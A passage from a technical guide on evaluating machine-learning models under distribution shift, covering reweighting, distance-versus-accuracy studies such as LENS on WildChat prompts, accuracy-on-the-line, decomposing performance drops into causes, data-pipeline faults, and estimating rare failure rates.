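At δ = 1, about 40% of messages are long, and the approximation estimates an error rate of 15.2%, close to the true rate of 15.1%. At δ = 1.8, about 60% are long, and it estimates 21%, while the true rate is 20%. In an experiment on classifying people's gender from images, this method found more harmful shifts than direct reweighting, in far less time, and its accuracy estimates were much more reliable.

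The limits still depend on judgement. If the company had assumed that δ would never exceed 1, it would have expected at most about 15% errors, and it would have been wrong about the new contact form.

Starting with the worst subpopulation of a given size therefore makes sense, because it requires fewer assumptions about how the data might change. If the model passes on that group, the company doesn't have to decide which shifts of that size are plausible. If it fails, the company can examine the group, ask whether anything could make such messages that common, and calculate the loss under shifts it considers possible.

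All of these calculations reweight the reference data, so, like importance weighting, they can't cover kinds of input that the data lack, and they would miss the company's rule change. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some things that happen there never happen in an emergency department.

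## Relating performance to how far the inputs have moved

Reweighting can't correct for kinds of target input that are missing from the reference data, but a tester can still measure how far the inputs have moved. Experiments so far suggest that whether a larger move means a bigger loss of accuracy depends heavily on the kind of shift.

### Testing whether distance predicts accuracy

One pair of datasets gives one distance and one change in accuracy, so the tester needs many settings. For the message company, these could be the last 12 months, or the countries where it has customers. It would then:

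1. measure the distance between each setting's messages and the reference messages
2. measure the classifier's accuracy in each setting on a labelled random sample
3. fit a line that predicts accuracy from distance
4. check the line on settings left out of the fit.

Few companies have enough settings to estimate the relation precisely. With 12 months of data, a correlation of 0.5 between distance and loss has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.83, so there may be no relation. Comparisons that share a setting can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Comparing nine countries with one another gives 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of reference and target data, but one unusual country affects 16 of them.

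Results from other people's data are of limited help because, as Yu and colleagues point out, earlier studies of predicting performance under shift used different models, datasets and measures of success.

### A study of real prompts

LENS, the method that *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* introduced in April 2026, applies this procedure to language models. Its data come from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. Seegmiller and Preum, who ran the study, kept about 479,000 conversations in English and used only the first prompt and answer from each. They divided these in three ways:

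| What differs | Groups | Settings | Training data of the tested model | Training data of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 periods of equal size | 64 | Earlier periods only | All periods up to and including the test period |
| Users | 8 groups, by when people joined and how often they wrote | 56 | Another group | The test group |
| Place | 9 places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo | 72 | Another place | The test place |

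The 192 settings use 27 different training sets for the tested models. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set, producing 81 models. In every setting, the tested model and its rival answered the same 100 prompts from the new setting. GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie, making 57,600 comparisons in total.

They measured the distance between old and new prompts in four ways:

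- MAUVE, described earlier, is lower for a bigger shift.
- The Δ-score is the chance that a random new prompt is more typical of the old prompts than a random old prompt is. It is 0.5 without a shift and lower with one.
- Perplexity rises when the fine-tuned model finds the words of the new prompts harder to predict.
- BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words the two collections share, so a lower value means a bigger shift.

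These are the averages over the three base models:

| Setting | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Users | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

(The last three columns don't quite add up to 100%.)

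### What a 73% loss means

On average, the tested models lost 73% of their comparisons, meaning that GPT-4o preferred the answer of a rival trained on prompts from the new setting. Seegmiller and Preum call this a large drop in performance, but the figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy. The study doesn't compare a model's answers in the new setting with its own answers in the old one, so a model could lose most of these comparisons without having got any worse.

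Two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, so they wouldn't score zero either. At the tie rate for the time settings, each would lose about 41% of all comparisons, and the tested models lost 44%. Excluding ties, the tested models' rivals won 54% of comparisons over time, 98% between user groups and 99% between places.

Part of this contrast comes from the experimental design. In one time setting, a model trained on periods 0 to 3 was compared with a baseline trained on periods 0 to 7, on prompts from period 7. About half of the baseline's training data came from periods 0 to 3, and only about an eighth from period 7. In the other settings, the baselines were trained only on data from the test group or the test place. The 44% and the 87% therefore measure the loss against very different baselines, and would differ even if the shifts were equally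 harmful.

The figures for users and places are still surprisingly high, because both models in a comparison started from the same base model and had the same amount of fine-tuning. A model trained on prompts from New York seems unlikely to give a worse answer to nearly every prompt from Pennsylvania.

Templated prompts may explain some of it. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but found that some heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with different contents. If a template appears in both the rival's training data and the test prompts, the rival was trained on near copies of the test prompts. Templates probably don't explain all of it, because the loss rate varied by only about four points between user-group settings, and some of those groups wrote rarely.

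The study includes 72 pairs of random samples as a baseline for distance but no such baseline for losses. To get one, a tester could train two models on separate random samples from the same user group and have GPT-4o compare them. If one won 98% of the decided comparisons, the procedure would be faulty. To find out how much the templates matter, the tester could assign whole users, instead of single prompts, to training or testing.

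### How closely distance followed loss

As the gap between the training periods and the test period grew, the MAUVE score fell, indicating a greater distance between the inputs, and the loss rate generally rose. Seegmiller and Preum report a similar pattern for users and places, but the paper's text gives no correlation coefficient for any of the three.

Within each kind of setting, loss rates varied little, so there was little for a distance to predict. For each base model, their standard deviation was two to five points. With 100 comparisons per setting, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about five points at a loss rate of 44%, and about three at 88%. The clearest exception is the model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California. The two sets of prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.54, far above the average of 0.05 for places, and the loss rate was 77%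 instead of the usual 88%.

Distance does not predict performance across different kinds of setting. On all four measures, prompts from another user group were closer to the training prompts than prompts from a later period were, yet the models lost about twice as often on them. By perplexity, different user groups were even slightly closer than random samples. The MAUVE score between Tokyo and California was 0.54, with a loss rate of 77%. The time settings averaged the same score, with a loss rate of 44%. Because the rivals differed, these figures don't prove that one shift did more harm than the other, but they do mean that a company couldn't use a MAUVE score from this study to predict its loss rate.

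### Accuracy on the line

Another approach is to keep the shift fixed and vary the model, to see whether accuracy on the reference data predicts accuracy on the target data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks.

Older theory gives only a loose limit. If d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each input's probability, then under covariate shift

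|accuracy on reference data − accuracy on target data| ≤ d

When the share of short messages fell from 80% to 40%, d was at least 0.4. With 90% accuracy on the reference data, accuracy on the target data could be anywhere from 50% to 100% even if d is exactly 0.4.

The real models followed a much more regular pattern. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy to z, as in the agreement method described earlier, and for many shifts the points then lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the converted target accuracy that the line accounts for.

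| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| New copy of CIFAR-10 | 0.997 |
| New copy of ImageNet | 0.996 |
| Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| New camera traps, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Ordinary random noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its accuracy on both the original CIFAR-10 test set and the new copy, but the linear relationship between the two accuracies stayed the same.

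The pattern did not hold for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the target data come from a new hospital. Models that were right on 95% of images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Baek and colleagues, who used the same collection of models, measured an R² of only 0.263.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why a line can appear. Suppose the inputs of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. Then

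z on target data ≈ (α/γ) · z on reference data

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to about 87.5%, or from 80% to about 72%. The random move has almost no effect if there are enough dimensions, because the classifier was fitted without information about the move's direction. Inputs can therefore move a long way without much change in accuracy.

The theory also suggests that the line should break if an adversary chooses the direction of the shift after seeing the model, or if the shift changes the pattern of variation within a class. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition by adding noise that varied in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

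### Effective robustness

A line like this gives a fairer way to compare models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* defines effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on target data − accuracy that the line predicts from the reference data

The paper gives the example of model A, whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and model B, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the target data are the new copy of ImageNet. Baek and colleagues fitted a line to that shift with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. The line predicts 68.7% for model A and 81.7% for model B, so A's effective robustness is +6.3 points and B's is −5.7. Model B is still slightly more accurate on the target data, so a company that cares only about those data should choose it.

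For this reason, the paper adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in target accuracy when developers add a technique to a given model. Adversarial training shows why both measures are necessary. Adversarially trained models did better than the line predicted on two video datasets, but for ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those datasets by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. The models had lost so much accuracy on ordinary images that they were less accurate on the videos too, despite beating the line.

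Most of the 204 models in the study had little effective robustness. The main exceptions on new datasets were models trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. On the new copy of ImageNet, three of them were between 1.1 and 2.1 points above the line. Another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below it. These models are old, but the measure is still useful. If most models lose ten points on the target data and the company's own model loses twenty, the problem is at least partly in that model.

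Fitting the line requires labelled target data and results from several models. The method based on agreement between models does not need those labels, but it works only where the relationship is linear.

### When better reference scores mean worse target scores

A model can improve on the reference data by relying on a spurious feature. Suppose the message company's app is at first open only to customers with urgent orders, so that a message's channel (app or website) gives the right answer 90% of the time. The company later opens the app to everyone, and the channel is then right only 40% of the time. If a classifier goes by the channel in a share r of cases, and otherwise reads the text with 80% accuracy, its accuracy is

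reference: 80% + r × 10 points
target: 80% − r × 40 points

A classifier that ignores the channel scores 80% on both the reference and target data. One that relies on the channel half the time scores 85% on the reference data and 60% on the target data, and one that always relies on it scores 90% and 40%. The line relating target score to reference score slopes down, so choosing the model with the best reference score means choosing the worst one for the target data.

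Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in real data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each, with different random settings and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the networks, more passes tended to raise accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals varied little, and the pattern became obvious only when they added models trained to rely on different features.

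Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns, of varying strength, in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed this because those studies compared too narrow a range of models. When they plotted only the models with ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the downward slopes disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar reference accuracies and very different target accuracies.

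The choice of target data can also hide the problem. A model may learn that animals on grass are cows and animals on sand are camels, an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, the shortcut still works and the model passes. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) identify the shifts that reveal reliance on such features and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under them. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show the line, so they consider these benchmarks unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious features. The benchmarks may still represent shifts that matter to somebody. To test for shortcuts, they recommend looking for events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

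An upward line can be real even when some groups of examples show the opposite pattern. Suppose model B is ten points more accurate than model A on 60% of the target data and five points less accurate on the other 40%. Overall, it is four points more accurate. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples from another setting that the best models got wrong.

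In some benchmarks, the groups that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found made up more than half of the target data, and within them the correlation between reference and target accuracy was as low as about −0.9. A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, but they report that the examples in each group are related in meaning, which would be unlikely if the examples had been selected by chance. The groups also differ from the examples that models most often get wrong, for which the correlation is close to zero.

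### Experiments that control the distance

In data from real use, a distant setting usually differs from a near one in many ways. Researchers can separate distance from these other differences by creating the training data themselves. Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, trained image models to look at two bars in a chart and estimate the shorter one's height as a percentage of the taller one's. They divided the possible ratios into 94 narrow ranges and set aside 19 for testing and 19 for validation. From the other 56, they chose 28 for training in one of four ways:

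- at random
- spread out as evenly as possible
- as far as possible from the test ratios
- only the smallest ones.

Everything else about the charts stayed the same, and all models in a run took the same test. Over 800 models, training on random or evenly spread ratios gave the most accurate estimates. Even spacing did better than random choice, especially when there were few different ratios to learn from. Training on ratios far from the test ratios made the models less reliable, even though those training ratios came from the same overall range as the random ones. A tester who compared only the highest and lowest values in the two datasets would have missed this difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' errors depend simply on the distance between training and test data. The result is strong for one task with one measurable quantity, but prompts and photographs have no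 such obvious scale for measuring distance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with language models. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They then tested the models on problems with different combinations of steps, lengths or prompt formats. Accuracy fell as the tests moved away from the training data, and they concluded that step-by-step reasoning is brittle outside the training distribution.

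A small model that has seen only letter puzzles has had little chance to learn general procedures, so its failure doesn't show that a large model would fail in the same way. The experiment used small models because it is hard to know what counts as far from a large model's training data.

### The probability of the right output

A language model's accuracy can also depend on how unusual the right answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

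GPT-4 is long out of date. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. o1 did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the right output was. Neither set of results covers the leading models of 2026, so a tester who relies on one of those models would have to repeat the experiment.

A distance between prompts can easily miss this effect, because the coded messages look like gibberish whether or not the decoded text is likely. To check for it, the tester needs to know the right outputs. The tester can write problems of equal length with likely and unlikely answers, use another language model to score how likely each answer is, and compare accuracy on the two groups.

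### Why equal distances do unequal harm

If the right answers stay the same, the drop in accuracy is the product of two quantities:

drop = d × (accuracy on inputs that became rarer − accuracy on inputs that became more common)

Here d is again the total variation distance, and each accuracy is an average weighted by how much the share of each input changed. A distance measure such as MAUVE or PSI contains no information about the difference in accuracy. Some examples for the message classifier:

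| Change | d | Accuracy on what became rarer | Accuracy on what became more common | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long messages replace short ones | 0.4 | 95% | 70% | 10 points |
| Short messages replace long ones | 0.4 | 70% | 95% | −10 points |
| Short questions about refunds replace short questions about parcels | 0.4 | 95% | 94% | 0.4 points |
| A tenth of messages arrive in a new language | 0.1 | 90% | 50% | 4 points |

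The new language reduced accuracy ten times as much as the refunds did, although it moved the inputs only a quarter as far. When the company changed its rule about urgency, accuracy fell by six points even though d was zero. The formula did not apply in this case because the right answers had changed.

Distance is therefore most useful as a warning when the company measures it on properties that separate easy inputs from hard ones. For this classifier, a change in length matters more than a change in topic, and an increase in long messages matters more than a decrease. The company can find such properties by examining the errors in its labelled data. It can then check whether bigger changes in those properties came with bigger drops in performance in past months.

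Such a relation holds only for shifts like those used to fit it. If the company fitted its line to seasonal changes in message length, it can't use the line to predict performance on messages from customers in a new country, even if the inputs have moved the same distance. The line also doesn't cover distances greater than any in the past. In either case, the company should label a random sample of the new messages before relying on an estimate.

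## Splitting a drop in performance into its causes

Once the target data is labeled, the message company can see that the classifier's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 74% since the contact form and the urgency rule changed. The company wants to know how much of the 16-point drop came from the change in the mix of inputs and how much from the change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, because the two causes need different fixes.

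### Why the order matters

The company has measured only the 90% and the 74%. It can work out accuracy for the other two combinations by taking the share of each message length from one setting and the accuracy on each length from the other:

| Mix of messages | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% short | 90% | 88% |
| 40% short | 80% | 74% |

If the company changes the mix first, accuracy goes from 90% to 80% to 74%, so the mix accounts for 10 points and the rule for 6. If it changes the rule first, accuracy goes from 90% to 88% to 74%, so the rule accounts for 2 points and the mix for 14.

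Both calculations are correct. The new rule lowers accuracy on long messages by 10 points, which lowers overall accuracy by 2 points when 20% of messages are long and by 6 points when 60% are. The 4-point difference comes from the two changes together, and it counts toward whichever change is applied second.

Some methods fix the order in advance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) changes the inputs first. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for credit-risk models, also tests changes in the population first, then attributes the rest of the drop to degradation of the model. That remainder can include the effects of input changes that the earlier steps missed.

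The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each cause's contribution over all orders. It treats both causes alike, assigning (10 + 14)/2 = 12 points to the mix and (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points to the rule. Neither number is the accuracy the company would regain by reversing that change alone. Withdrawing the new rule today would raise accuracy from 74% to 80%, a gain of 6 points, while bringing back the old mix instead would raise it to 88%, a gain of 14. These gains add up to 20 points, more than the 16-point drop, because both include the 4 points that are lost only when the two changes occur together.

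Small samples make the split uncertain. With 1,000 reference labels and 400 target labels, the 6 points attributed to the rule have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 11.5, even if the company knows the mix exactly. The split is also an average over all messages, so it hides the fact that the rule did no harm on short ones here. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore looks for subgroups with a large drop, once an expert has chosen the smallest subgroup and smallest drop that matter.

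### Comparing the populations where they overlap

A tester can see whether the right answers have changed only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore make that comparison on a "shared distribution" S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the reference and target data, then

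s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For the message company, S is 64% short messages and 36% long ones. The drop then has three parts:

1. Going from the reference mix to S under the old rule lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%, or 4 points.
2. Going from the old rule to the new one, with the mix held at S, lowers it from 86% to 82.4%, or 3.6 points.
3. Going from S to the target mix under the new rule lowers it from 82.4% to 74%, or 8.4 points.

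The first and third parts both come from the mix, and Cai and colleagues caution that the division between them can be arbitrary. S can also be defined differently. For example, if s(x) is proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the rule accounts for 3.3 points instead of 3.6. In their experiments, the choice of S made little difference to the conclusions.

The weights come from a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and target inputs. If d(x) is the classifier's estimated probability that x comes from the target data, each reference example gets weight d(x) and each target example gets weight 1 − d(x). These weights never exceed 1, unlike ordinary importance weights.

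Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. They created three shifts with known causes and used the decomposition to choose a repair for each:

| Shift | Part of the drop that suggested the repair | Repair | Accuracy on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the data | Second (changed relation) | Add education to the inputs | 61% → 70% |
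| From people aged up to 25 only to the general population | Third (inputs rare or absent in training) | Train on more people of all ages | 66% → 73% |
| From a sample with too many people aged up to 25 to the general population | First (known but harder inputs became more common) | Reweight the old training data | 69% → 80% |

The researchers knew the causes beforehand, so the experiments test whether the method recognises them. Someone facing an unexplained drop in performance would still have to guess that education was the missing variable.

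The method can compare fewer inputs as the overlap shrinks. If a tenth of the company's messages arrive in a language that the reference data lack, S excludes them, and the method assigns all their errors to the third part. Any change in the rule for those customers would then look like a change in the mix, because there are no old answers to compare with the new ones. As with importance weights, an extra digit in every order number could leave almost no overlap. Cai and colleagues allow the tester to use a summary of x here too, but then a change in anything the summary leaves out can look like a changed relation.

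They also used the decomposition to find out why a method called DANN was no more accurate than ordinary training on new satellite photographs. DANN trains an image model so that its internal features look alike for old and new images. This reduced the loss from changed features, but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and right answers.

### Dividing the drop among more than two causes

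Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop more finely with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Suppose a customer's language affects the length of a message, and both affect whether it is urgent. The joint distribution is then a product of three mechanisms:

P(language) · P(length | language) · P(urgent | language, length)

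Each mechanism can change while the others stay the same, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Let v(C) be the drop in accuracy when only the mechanisms in the set C have changed. The Shapley value of mechanism m is

Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {m}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of mechanisms, |C| is the number in C, and the sum runs over all sets C without m. This is the average effect of changing m over all n! orders. To estimate v(C), the method reweights the reference data, multiplying one weight for each changed mechanism. The values add up to the whole drop. A mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero, and one whose change raised accuracy gets a negative value.

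In one case study, Zhang and colleagues removed some older patients from US Midwestern intensive-care data to create a known shift in age, then trained a model on the remaining patients to predict deaths in the South. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or about 30%, to age. When they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the score in the South improved by 10.8%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients, with or without the Midwestern data.

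The method requires the correct causal graph. In the fever example, accuracy falls from 93.5% to 90.5% when the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 30%. The disease causes the fever, so the mechanisms are P(disease) and P(fever | disease). Only P(disease) has changed, so it accounts for the entire 3-point drop.

Now suppose an analyst draws the arrow from fever to disease. The mechanisms are then P(fever) and P(disease | fever), and both have changed. Changing the share of fevers first lowers accuracy by 5.1 points, and changing the relation then raises it by 2.1. In the other order, changing the relation lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, and changing the share of fevers lowers it by another 0.7. The Shapley values are therefore 2.9 points for the share of fevers and 0.1 for the relation. They add up to the total drop of 3 points, as they should, so the analyst can't tell from the result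 that the arrow points the wrong way.

Zhang and colleagues point out that data alone generally can't show which way the arrows in a causal graph go. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) raises the related problem that, without causal knowledge or an assumption about what stayed the same, infinitely many transformations of the reference data could have produced the target data. The tester therefore has to get the graph from people who know how the data arise. Zhang and colleagues' method also assumes that the data include every variable in the graph and that the reference data cover every value in the target data.

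### Which cause dominates in real data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to tables of US census and traffic data. Their collection, WhyShift, has 169 pairs of reference and target data in its seven main settings. Among pairs with a drop of more than eight points, 87% had over half of the drop from a changed relation. (The paper's introduction puts the share of pairs at 80%.)

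The table shows one pair from each setting. R² again measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between reference accuracy and target accuracy, here across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each.

| Prediction and shift | Drop, points | Due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
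| Length of taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

(The researchers constructed the last shift by resampling.)

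Reference and target accuracy were most closely related in the two shifts that came mainly from a change in the mix of inputs. When the right answers change, a model's reference score predicts its target score poorly, so it makes sense to find the cause of a drop before using reference scores to choose a replacement model.

Concept shifts may not make up most shifts elsewhere, because most of these pairs compare places, and the natural shift over time in the table came mainly from the mix. Liu and colleagues suspect that changed relations are common in tabular data because it leaves out relevant variables. They expect them to be rarer in images and text, which usually contain most of what determines the right answer. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, revised August 2025) extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs and again found that changed relations were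 the most common. It also found that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

A missing variable can make a change in the mix of cases look like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Liu and colleagues found a likely example in the shift from California to Puerto Rico. The relation had changed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance and teaching, where language skills may affect pay. Adding English proficiency to the inputs reduced the drop in performance from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so a variable that helps with one shift may not help with another.

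Adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data improved accuracy more when the examples came from the group in which the relation had changed most than when they were drawn at random.

### When the fault is in the data pipeline

The inputs can also change because the software that prepares them has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the system fails to match some listeners with their records and enters zero for them. The shift in the inputs looks the same in both cases, but the second requires fixing the software.

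Importance weighting estimates the F1 score well in the first case, with an average error of 0.01. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms. In the second case, the error is 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing changed. The weighting treats active listeners with a false zero as inactive.

Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on labelled reference data, so their method needs no target labels:

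1. Use the pipeline's own records, such as the share of failed matches, to see which steps have changed.
2. Damage the reference inputs in the same way.
3. Reweight the reference examples to match the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the damaged inputs and score it against the known labels.
5. Undo one fault and score the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

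Suppose a fault arises after the change of form but before the change of rule. It cuts off the end of every long message, and accuracy on long messages falls from 70% to 55%. The company reproduces the fault by cutting its long reference messages at the same point. It gets the current mix from a record made before the fault, which shows that 60% of messages are long. The estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 55% = 71%, and fixing the fault would raise it by 9 points. With the old mix, the estimated gain would be only 3 points, because the fault would affect fewer messages.

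The researchers took real datasets with real or constructed changes in the population and added faults to the data. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when the fault was missing values.

| Method | Twelve TableShift datasets | Lost subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
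| Reproduce the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce the population change only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Reproduce both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes was usually best for other faults and measures too. However, when values were missing, assuming no change worked better for the F1 score on loan defaults. Matching the current population also reduced the average error of the estimated repair gain for every combination of dataset, fault type and measure.

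In a twelve-week simulation of the music service with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the system failed to match many users with their profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score.

The estimate also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The fall occurred even without the added faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause. Their method assumes that the relation between the unaffected variables and everything else, including the right answers, has stayed the same. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the method correct information about every fault. When four faults occurred at once and the researchers withheld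 information about some of them, the errors grew. The researchers did not test what happens when a tester blames the wrong step.

### Choosing a repair

A company that has labels for the target data and has kept the original messages can test for a pipeline fault by running the classifier on both the damaged and undamaged versions of the labelled messages and comparing the scores. It makes sense to do this first, because retraining on damaged inputs would fit the classifier to the fault, and fixing the fault later would shift the inputs again.

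If the mix of messages has changed but the right answers haven't, the old labels are still valid. The company can retrain with more weight on long messages, or collect new labels if the old data contain too few long messages. If the rule has changed, putting more weight on old long messages could make the model perform worse, because some of their labels are now wrong. The company then has to relabel those messages under the new rule or collect new messages and label them.

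The number of points assigned to a cause doesn't determine how many retraining will recover. The Shapley value assigns 12 points to the mix, but that loss is measured against the old conditions, when the classifier was already wrong on 30% of long messages. A better classifier might recover more than 12 points, while one without the information needed to judge urgency might recover almost none. The company can measure the recovery by testing the retrained classifier on newly labelled messages held out of training.

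## Rare outputs and failures that sampling misses

Even a large random test can miss a failure that will happen every day in use. Suppose a language model answers n randomly chosen prompts and none of the answers is harmful. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

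If a model is tested on 10,000 prompts and none fail, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million queries a day could therefore have up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million tests with no failures.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the prompts came from. Suppose the model fails on every prompt in some dialect, and one in 100,000 prompts in the test distribution is in that dialect. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none in the dialect. If the service opens in a region where 1% of prompts are in the dialect, its failure rate there is 1%, more than 30 times the bound. The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every failure, and it doubles if the tester would notice only half of them.

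### Rare answers to the same prompt

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a failure can be rare even among answers to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Each model answered each request once by always choosing the most likely next word, then 10,000 times by sampling its words at random. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

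| Model | One answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and its errors matter more as the number of answers grows. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to get at least one harmful answer, even if the model were perfectly safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A person should therefore read the flagged answers, at least for requests with only one or two of them.

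### Importance sampling

Plain sampling is inefficient for rare events because nearly every sample is a success. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution Q, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change with weights:

failure rate = average over samples from Q of [P(x) / Q(x)] · C(x)

Here P(x) is the input distribution of interest, and C(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise.

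Suppose a model fails only on messages that contain three particular words, each of which occurs independently in 1% of messages. The failure rate is 0.01³, or one in a million. A tester generates messages in which each word has a 50% chance of occurring. One message in eight now causes a failure, and each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. The estimated failure rate is 1/8 × 0.000008, which is again one in a million. With 1,000 messages, its standard error is about 8% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 143 million messages to be as precise.

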